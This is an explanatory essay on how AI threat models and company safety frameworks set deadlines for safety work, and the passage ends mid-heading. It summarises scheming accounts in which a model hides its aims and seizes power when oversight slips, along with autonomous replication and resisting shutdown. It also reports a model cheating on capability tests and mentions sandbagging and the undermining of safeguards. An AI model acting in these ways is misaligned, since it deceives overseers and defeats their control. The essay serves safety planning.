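# How different AI threat models set different deadlines for safety work

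## What a threat model is and why it sets a deadline

AI safety work is the research, engineering and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing severe harm. Much of it takes years, and AI systems gain new abilities in the meantime, so companies, governments and researchers need some idea of when each piece must be finished. The deadlines differ because different harms become possible at different levels of AI ability. If a chatbot could coach an amateur through making a nerve agent, its developer would need a working safeguard before it released the chatbot to the public. A method for catching a model that hides its aims has to work sooner, before staff give that model access to the company's own computers. Laws that protect ordinary people's influence in a heavily automated economy could perhaps come later, though legislatures are slow and would have to start early.

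### From threat model to deadline

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm. A usable one identifies the actor, the route and the capabilities the AI system would need. Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) gives one for chemical and biological weapons. He argues that some of these weapons are plausibly within reach of a person with the right expertise, a modest budget and no especially rare materials. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it this way. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. An AI model that could do the same would in effect give every user an expert coach. Considering the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic, Karnofsky thinks damage in the trillions of dollars is plausible.

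In this account, the shortage of expertise protects the public, so the analyst can work out what the AI would have to supply. Karnofsky's answer is advice good enough to give a substantial chance of success to someone with a college education, moderate time and money, and no deep expertise. A capability threshold is a described level of ability, like this one, at which a harm becomes plausible unless safeguards are in place. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds in much the same way. The company traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its report compares twelve companies' policies.

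A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk once the capability exists. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users do with it, or guard its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Safeguards also include public defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The deadline for a safeguard is the point when a model reaches the threshold, because the safeguard has to be working by then. Planning the work around actual dates requires a forecast of AI progress and an estimate of how long the safeguard takes to build.

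Some harms do not need a deadline in this sense. Karnofsky leaves out risks that quick, cheap measures can remove, since a developer can take those measures as soon as the risk looks plausible. He also leaves out harms that society could contain after the first incidents. His example is AI that is very good at fraud. Early cases might push banks to spend more on detection, which would limit losses before they grew too large. The remaining cases are those in which protection is slow or costly to build and the damage could be enormous before anyone adapts. His cut-off is a nontrivial chance of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion. He offers it as a sketch based on informal estimates.

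A threat model can also have too little detail to set a deadline. Joseph Carlsmith divides his argument that AI systems may seek power over people into six claims and gives each a probability, but he doesn't describe how developers come to build the dangerous system. In *Threat Model Literature Review*, members of Google DeepMind's safety team say this omission made it hard to draw concrete research questions from the argument. Without those questions, there is little work to schedule.

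### Before release and after it

Safeguards against misuse by customers are due by public release, but internal deployment, a company's own use of its model, may begin earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* covers the risks of this period. Outsiders could steal the model, employees could secretly misuse it, and the model itself could sabotage research or copy its weights off the company's machines if it pursued goals that nobody intended. A company can cut off customers' access and stop using the model internally, but the weights remain on its servers, where a thief could take them. Security against theft is therefore due by the time a dangerous model exists, whether or not anyone plans to release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly reflects this by setting safeguards due before deployment at one capability level and during development at a higher one.

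Protections built into an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, must be in place at release because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers of closed models rely on a combination of training, content classifiers and enforcement of their usage rules. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the classifiers, has no account for the developer to suspend, and may be able to retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. The built-in protections must therefore also survive tampering. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, judge that careful filtering of the training data is currently the safeguard hardest to remove afterwards. Developers have to do this filtering before training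 starts, which makes the deadline earlier still.

### The main routes to harm

Weapons misuse and cyberattack both involve people who do harm with an AI system's help. Besides the amateur with an AI coach, weapons misuse includes a state programme with moderate resources that uses AI to match a team of top experts. A state would make much more determined attempts than an amateur to steal or trick the model, and safeguards would have to withstand them. For cyberattack, Karnofsky considers AI that could raise a middling state's operations to the level of the best intelligence services. He also considers AI with a narrower ability, finding exploitable software flaws at a far higher rate. Defenders can use the same ability to find and patch flaws, so the danger depends heavily on who gets to use it first.

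In autonomous replication, an AI system obtains computing power and runs copies of itself without human permission. The system would have to move its weights to new hardware, buy machines or get them some other way, and keep running while people tried to shut it down. In scheming, an AI system pursues aims that conflict with its developers' and hides those aims. The DeepMind reviewers summarise one such account by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a developer trains a model to plan well and satisfy human raters. The model comes to understand its own training, behaves well while people are in control, and moves to take power when their control slips. A scheming system could do its damage from inside the company that built it, without copying itself anywhere.

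Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It requires no attack or deception. The closest term in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is "passive loss of control", in which people adopt AI so widely and rely on it so heavily for decisions that human control weakens. Because the change builds up through many ordinary choices, its threshold is harder to locate than that of a weapon or a hacking tool.

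Automated AI research matters mainly because it could bring all the other thresholds closer. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top research teams at the frontier had no more than a few hundred people each, and that AI able to do their work could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. Models might then pass several thresholds in quick succession, leaving no time to build safeguards for each in turn. He concludes that it might be important to prepare for a wide range of risks, including some that seem speculative, before AI reaches this point. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* similarly argues that if a model can automate AI research, nobody can give strong assurances that it will not gain other dangerous capabilities, so its weights may need better protection against theft than those of a model that is dangerous in only one field.

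The entries below for weapons, cyberattack and AI research largely follow Karnofsky. Those for replication and scheming draw on the capabilities that the safety report by Bengio and colleagues lists as relevant to loss of control. The safeguard against gradual disempowerment is the least settled entry.

| Route | Actor | Capability it needs | Safeguard that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | An amateur or small group; a state programme of moderate means | Expert-level advice through the whole of production and release; for a state, help that matches a top team | Refusals that users cannot get round; secure weights; screening of DNA orders |
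| Cyberattack | A state programme of moderate means, or another attacker | Operations on a par with the best intelligence services, or much faster discovery of valuable software flaws | Restricted access; secure weights; faster patching by defenders |
| Autonomous replication | The AI system itself | Copying its weights, obtaining money and computing power, passing identity checks, resisting shutdown | Secure weights; monitoring of internal use; controls on access to computing power |
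| Scheming | An AI system whose aims conflict with its developers' | Long-range planning, recognition of tests, deception, evasion of oversight | Alignment training that prevents such aims; monitoring and control that work even if training fails |
| Automated AI research | An AI company or a state, including one that has stolen a model | All the work of a top research team at similar cost, or any other means of greatly speeding up AI progress | Security against state espionage; a plan to detect misaligned AI; regulation and international coordination |
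| Gradual disempowerment | No single actor: firms, governments and individuals, each acting for their own reasons | Replacing people in most economic, cultural and political roles | Laws and institutions that preserve human influence when human labour is no longer needed |

### What has to be ready

A deadline can apply to a safeguard in a product, a research result, or a change in society's defences or institutions. Each requires different people to act and has different consequences if it is late.

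When the technique for a safeguard already exists, building it into a product takes engineering, testing and money. The developer also has some control over the timetable, since it can hold back the model until the safeguard works. Protection against AI-generated child abuse imagery is close to this case. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) describes the science as comparatively mature and lists the main obstacles as standards, adoption and making safeguards hard to remove.

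Researchers cannot guarantee a result by a given date. Karnofsky's example is reliable refusal. When he wrote, users could still trick commercial models into helping with almost anything, and he saw no guarantee that researchers would solve the problem on any particular schedule. The Singapore Consensus gives other examples, including tests that remain valid when a model recognises them as tests. This kind of research must be finished well before the safeguard that depends on it is due, because developers need time to turn a finding into something that works reliably in use. If the finding does not come, adding engineers will not make the safeguard ready on time, and the developer can only wait or go ahead without it.

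Changes in society's defences depend on people outside the AI companies: DNA suppliers that screen their orders, operators of power and water systems that patch their software, legislators, and sometimes several governments acting together. If one developer waits to release a model, that gives these people little extra time if a competitor releases a similar one. The Singapore Consensus added societal resilience as a separate area of research in 2026, on the grounds that efforts to prevent harm were not enough by themselves.

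A single threat model can require every kind of work. To guard against weapons misuse, a developer has to make its own model's refusals robust, researchers have to find a way to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that nobody can train it back in, and DNA suppliers around the world have to screen what they sell. The same threshold sets the deadline for all this work, but some of it may have to start years before the rest.

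### Why "before AGI" is too coarse

People often set a simpler deadline for safety work, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches humans across most mental work, or superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways. In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner argues that AGI has become too vague to serve as a milestone. Some definitions are based on economically valuable work, others on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and others on whether it can do everything a human mind can. AI abilities develop unevenly, so a system could meet one definition long before another. By early 2026, some serious people had announced that AGI was here while others still put it a decade or more away, so they disagreed about whether a "before AGI" deadline had already passed. Toner prefers specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs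 people to supply its energy and chips.

The philosopher Toby Ord disagrees in part. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he defends AGI as a useful idea for planning from a distance, though he grants that it becomes less useful as AI approaches it. For many purposes, he writes, plans should produce results before AI changes civilisation dramatically. His three examples of that point are when AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, when it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and when it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These examples are precise enough for choosing a career or founding an organisation, which is what Ord has in mind, but too loose for scheduling a safeguard. Takeover bears most on scheming, unemployability on gradual disempowerment, and faster progress on automated research, and the three may not arrive together.

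The main problem with "before superintelligence" as a deadline is that it is too late. An AI that advises people on weapons would need a human expert's knowledge of a narrow field, and could be dangerous while still poor at most other things. Even for a takeover by AI, the useful deadline may come well before the takeover. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that planners should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. That might be the day developers deploy the dangerous system, the day they finish training it, or years earlier, if weaker systems or the people who use them have already pushed events off course. He supports this with scenarios and a comparison with European colonial conquest, but says the arguments are not conclusive.

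A company deciding whether to release a model next month needs to know which thresholds that model has reached, so a deadline of "before superintelligence" doesn't help. Researchers have to allow time for developers to use their findings, and legislatures have to allow time between passing a law and enforcing it. Both have to count back from the particular capability they are worried about.

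## How a capability level is turned into a date

The latest start date for a piece of safety work is the crossing date, when a model first reaches the capability threshold, minus the lead time and a margin for error:

latest start date = crossing date − lead time − margin

The lead time covers developing, testing and installing the safeguard. Slack is the time between today and the latest start date. Suppose a developer expects a model to cross a threshold in 20 months, needs 12 months to build the safeguard and wants a margin of 3 months. It has 5 months of slack before it must start. If the safeguard needed 18 months instead, slack would be minus one month and the work would already be late. The developer could then hurry, settle for a weaker safeguard or hold back the model. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, warned of this last case in his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments”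 for Extreme Security*, saying that safety work could become the rate-limiting step in developing more advanced models.

Engineers can often estimate a lead time from similar projects. The crossing date is harder to estimate because it depends on how fast AI improves. The usual approach is to find a measure of ability that has risen steadily and extend its trend to the threshold.

### Extending a trend

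METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of this kind, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

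The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

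If the current horizon is H₀ and it doubles every D months, then after t months it will be H₀ × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to the threshold horizon H∗ and solving for t gives the wait:

t = D × log₂(H∗/H₀)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. Going from 16 hours, or two working days, to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 3.3 doublings. At 4 months per doubling, that takes about 13 months.

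The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a doubling time of 8 months would make it 27 months. An error of a factor of two in either horizon adds or removes one doubling, which is 4 months here. The threshold horizon can easily be wrong by more than that, because METR's tests don't show how long a task a model must be able to complete before it could, for instance, run a research project unaided. An analyst who set the threshold at 1,600 hours, a little under a working year, would expect to wait 27 months instead of 13.

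METR measures public models and plots them by release date. A company may have had the same ability internally for some time before release, which would make the crossing date for safeguards due by internal deployment earlier than the public trend suggests.

### METR's measurements and their limits

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the time horizon would take about 21, 14 or 10 months to rise from 16 to 160 hours, so the choice of period moves the crossing date by most of a year. The choice of tasks also moves the date, but by less. METR's previous task set had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, compared with 131 for the new one.

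The current horizon has become hard to measure because the best models can do almost every task in the test. In January, the leading model in METR's revised estimates, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR stressed how noisy this estimate was. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long.

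The next measurement was less reliable because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, when METR tried to measure the model's time horizon in June, it got about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, using the lowest figure instead of the highest delays the projected date for reaching any given horizon by about 18 months.

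The rate of progress seems better established than the current level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. With a 4-month doubling time, an error that size moves the date when the trend reaches a given capability level by nearly 5 months.

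A doubling time fitted to the years 2023 to 2025 may be too short for the years ahead, because leading models were then passing through a range of task lengths where progress was easier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

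All of these figures are for software tasks that a computer can mark. METR notes that the tasks are tidier than most real work, and that the times it uses for humans are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of someone who knows the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on AI's performance in actual work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons in real work were always 1/33 as long as those on the trend line, they would reach a given length about 20 months later. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which uses horizons estimated from a general index of AI ability.

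*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

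How much this delays a crossing date depends on the threat model. An attacker can usually tell at once whether hacking software works, so progress on tasks a computer can mark is fairly good evidence about cyberattack. It is weaker evidence about AI that chooses research directions. Even for cyberattack, the general software trend is only a rough guide. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 3 hours on hacking tasks, a quarter of its METR figure. It also estimates that horizons on these tasks have doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. The results depended heavily on how much text a model could produce while working. When the researchers reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed attempts with a larger allowance, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equivalent to about 10 months of progress at the estimated doubling rate.

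### Allowing for uncertainty

Even people who know the data well misjudge the pace. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance of it being below 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The trend could also steepen as AI speeds up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before.

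A planner can deal with this by treating the crossing date as a range of possibilities. Suppose the date follows a normal distribution with a mean of 24 months from now and a standard deviation of 8 months. There is a 10% chance that a model crosses the threshold by month 14. If the safeguard takes nine months to build and the planner will accept at most a 10% chance of being late, work must start by month 5. Planning on the mean would allow a start in month 15, but the safeguard would then have only an even chance of being ready in time.

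| Accepted chance that the safeguard is late | Crossing date to plan for | Latest start for nine months of work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Month 24 | Month 15 |
| 20% | Month 17 | Month 8 |
| 10% | Month 14 | Month 5 |
| 5% | Month 11 | Month 2 |
| 1% | Month 5 | Nearly 4 months ago |

The margin in the formula is the difference between the mean crossing date and the date in the middle column. At a 10% risk it is about 10 months, which is longer than the work would take. A more certain forecaster, with a standard deviation of 4 months instead of 8, could halve the margin without accepting more risk. How much risk to accept depends on the potential damage. For a safeguard against a pandemic, a planner might well choose the last row of the table, in which case the work would already be overdue even though the mean crossing date was two years away.

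Lead times are uncertain too. If the nine-month lead time had a standard deviation of 4 months, independent of the crossing date, the latest start at 10% risk would move from month 5 to about the middle of month 4. The effect is small here because the crossing date is much more uncertain. It would be larger for a research problem that might take two years or ten.

### When open-weight models catch up

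Misuse has a second deadline. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level as a company's closed one, an attacker can use it to avoid the company's safeguards. Defences outside the company, such as patched software and screening of DNA orders, have to be working by then. This deadline is the crossing date plus the time open-weight models take to catch up.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates this delay by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finding when a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. The delay grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a single figure depends partly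 on when it is measured.

Open-weight models may lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability. The research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In May Epoch AI had found an average delay of four months in general ability. Results from two government testing bodies are less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from the six to ten months that AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared GLM-5.2 with a closed model from December 2025 in general ability but with one from February 2026 in hacking, which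 implies a shorter delay in hacking than overall.

The delay might continue to shrink. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at 4.4 months on METR's tasks and finds that the horizons of open-weight models are doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. All these figures compare public models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true delay longer. The figures also don't account for theft, which could give an attacker a closed model on the day the company finishes it.

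For planning, the differences between these estimates are small compared with the uncertainty about the crossing date. In the earlier example, there is a 10% chance of crossing by month 14. If open-weight models follow 4 months later, work on a public defence that takes 18 months to build would have to start now. If they follow 7 months later, it could start 3 months from now.

### The adaptation buffer

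In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner proposed using this delay deliberately. She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society isn't ready to prevent them, but she thinks trying to deny access indefinitely would fail.

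Toner's reason is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Training the best model takes an enormous computing cluster, which a government could track. A model that can help a novice make a virus needs such a cluster only at first. Within a couple of years, she writes, a similar model may run on a gaming chip in a laptop. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that this takes a year or less. Toner compares the situation to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective over time.

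Toner calls the period before a dangerous ability becomes widespread an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee the ability, which may be before any model has it. During the buffer, governments and companies could help power and water operators improve their security, use the best models for defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She isn't a specialist in these fields and offers the measures only as illustrations. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more attention to adaptation alongside attempts to control what AI systems can do.

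Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and better forecasting can lengthen it by giving earlier warning. Because open-weight models are only months behind, earlier warning can probably add more time. Planners can't finish a two-year programme to secure water systems within a delay of three to seven months, but they could if they acted on a forecast made 18 months before the first capable model. They would have to spend the money before anyone could show them the danger.

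Even a delay of a few months lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Some critics of restrictions see little value left in the delay. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies that governments can no longer confine AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users. That is a good argument against relying on closed models for long-term protection, but a less convincing one against short delays.

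The more serious objection is that the buffer may be too short for the people who most need it. A software company can issue a patch in days, but a hospital or a small water utility may take years to replace old equipment. Hospitals and utilities also can't count on safeguards in open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety group SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of hacking and risky biology tasks, and it refused none of them. Toner concedes much of this. If AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't like society's chances. She also worries that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon jumped when it was given a larger working allowance, which suggests that this can happen without retraining.

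Restricting access fails if one barrier fails. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives this as a reason to spread defences across society, and warns that governments that neglect these defences may later resort to harsher and less effective controls. Toner suspects that many supporters of restriction really want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare, which is close to her own position.

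She doesn't apply the argument to AI takeover. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. There may also be no buffer, since the first model able to escape its developers' control would already be running on their computers.

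## If-then commitments in company safety frameworks

An AI company controls some deadlines, because it can refuse to train, use or release a model until a safeguard works. An if-then commitment is a promise to do this. Karnofsky (2024) gives the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if necessary.

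Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. METR introduced it that year, and in September Anthropic published the first company policy built on it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar policies. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

If-then commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the pace of AI can accept the same commitment. People who expect a dangerous capability soon can expect the commitment to require strong safeguards soon, while people who think the capability will never arrive can expect it to require little more than testing. Karnofsky suggests that companies use their forecasts of AI progress to decide how many people should work on each safeguard. Anthropic had said that several of its safety and security teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready.

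### The parts of a commitment

In Karnofsky's worked example, the threat is again an AI system that coaches amateurs in making chemical or biological weapons. The developer tests each model for the tripwire capability, his term for a capability threshold that triggers a commitment. If a model has it, the developer must ensure that a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice and that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights.

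The commitment then specifies what must wait. In this example, a developer without the safeguards may not release the model or even store it. The ban on storage also limits training, because a developer that finished training such a model would already be storing it. Karnofsky concludes that the developer would probably have to pause when a model came close to the tripwire.

Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation that the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assigns it to "the appropriate governance function" without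 naming that function. Karnofsky thought regulators might eventually enforce if-then commitments.

In his second 2024 paper, Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a good tripwire. It should come from a plausible threat model, require safeguards that are hard to build, and involve the very high potential damage described earlier. Its description should be clear enough to help people design a test, and the capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon. To keep to the near term, he mostly considers abilities that some people already have and imagines an AI system that works through a computer, as a remote employee would.

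Because these commitments need a clear test, he proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within about a year. For weapons, a model might coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help with a real attack, but no practical test could show this, so the developer should assume that the model can help. Developers can also use a limit eval to design cheaper tests. If a model must be able to pass a cheap test to pass the limit eval, one that fails the cheap test is probably safe in that respect.

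OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which risks to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and impossible with the tools available in 2021, and it must either be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Gradual disempowerment fits these criteria badly, since no test of a single model measures it and its effects build up slowly.

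### How the waiting step sets the deadline

In OpenAI's framework, the deadline for safeguards depends on a model's capability level. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. For a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before release, but it must secure the model's weights earlier, during development. For a Critical model, it must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

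Suppose a company expects a model to cross a threshold during training in month 8, staff to start using it widely in month 11, and customers to get it in month 16. With no margin, work on a safeguard that takes nine months to build must start by month 7 if the safeguard is due before release, or by month 2 if it is due before wide internal use. If it is due when the model crosses the threshold, the company should have started a month ago.

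One threshold can set several of these deadlines. When a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before release and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI requires only secure weights at the High level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

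Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, because it judges that background checks and access restrictions are adequate for employees who might misuse a model. For automated AI research and for models that might evade oversight, it also requires safeguards before internal deployments it considers high-risk. Further development can proceed before any of these safeguards are ready, provided the model weights are adequately secured.

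OpenAI lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of an existing model, and says its tests should then account for users who retrain the model. Google DeepMind allows itself to apply weaker security than recommended if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. The deadline therefore depends on how the company weighs benefits against risks, as well as on the model's abilities.

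Competitors' actions can also change a company's commitments. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind similarly considers what other public models can do. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Since a February 2026 rewrite, most of Anthropic's promises to delay have depended on what its competitors do.

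The frameworks are less exact about when work should start. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. This helps only if OpenAI can see the likelihood early enough. An unsigned critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the current version hardly mentions forecasting, whereas the previous one suggested that OpenAI would predict threshold crossings and prepare for them.

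### The three frameworks compared

Anthropic originally organised its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level required stricter precautions than the one below. A model needed ASL-3 precautions if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. As Karnofsky describes it, ASL-3 required security that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to beat and that states could beat only at significant expense. It also required strong protection against misuse, including a fast response to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules.

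The original scheme required Anthropic to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic dropped this rule in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in groups. In October 2024, it had already redefined an ASL from a class of models together with their safeguards to the safeguards alone, so that a particular capability could trigger a particular upgrade. Anthropic now uses ASLs only for the protections on existing models. For future models, it describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and leaves the exact controls open.

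OpenAI's first framework had four levels. The company removed "low" and "medium" in 2025 because they did not affect its decisions. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels for harms that would be significant but not severe, with proportionately lighter requirements.

In the table below, a threshold is a capability level that triggers a review or safeguards. "Studied" means the company is researching the threat but has not set a threshold. OpenAI's column describes the April 2025 version of its framework. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was working on a replacement.

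| Threat model | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | One critical and one tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Absent | Studied | Covered by the same levels as biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattack | Absent | High and Critical | One critical level |
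| Autonomous replication | Absent | Studied | No separate level |
| Scheming | One threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Studied | One tracked level, for stealth and awareness of its situation |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two critical levels |
| Manipulation | Absent | Removed in 2025 | One exploratory critical level |
| Gradual disempowerment | Absent | Absent | Absent |

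All three companies have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. A company may address dangers missing from its table entry in other ways. Anthropic, for example, also has a usage policy, and says its framework covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes. But if a framework has no threshold for a danger, it doesn't set a point at which safeguards against that danger become due.

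Anthropic and OpenAI both give autonomous replication less weight in their safety frameworks than they once did. Anthropic had a threshold for it in 2023 but changed it a year later to a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing and faster preparation, because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not require ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI used to include replication in a broader category called Model Autonomy, but now considers the threat model too undeveloped for a threshold.

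OpenAI also studies two kinds of hidden misbehaviour, deliberately performing poorly on tests and undermining safeguards. If it finds either in a model that is High or Critical in another category, it plans to take this into account when it judges the model's tests and safeguards. Scheming of this kind therefore affects a deadline mainly when the model also has another dangerous ability.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it thought the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agrees that society must respond but does not think this excuses OpenAI. He points out that OpenAI's earlier Critical level for persuasion described a model that could create content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief, and that such a model would be a serious danger.

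Policies in the wider industry vary more. METR's comparison found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and measures to protect model weights in eleven. Nine gave conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development. Only seven companies stated that they intended to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Eleven policies covered biological or chemical weapons in some form, but only six covered automated AI research. Only the policy of Magic, a company that builds coding models, listed autonomous replication as a separate threat.

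### How companies judge that a model has crossed

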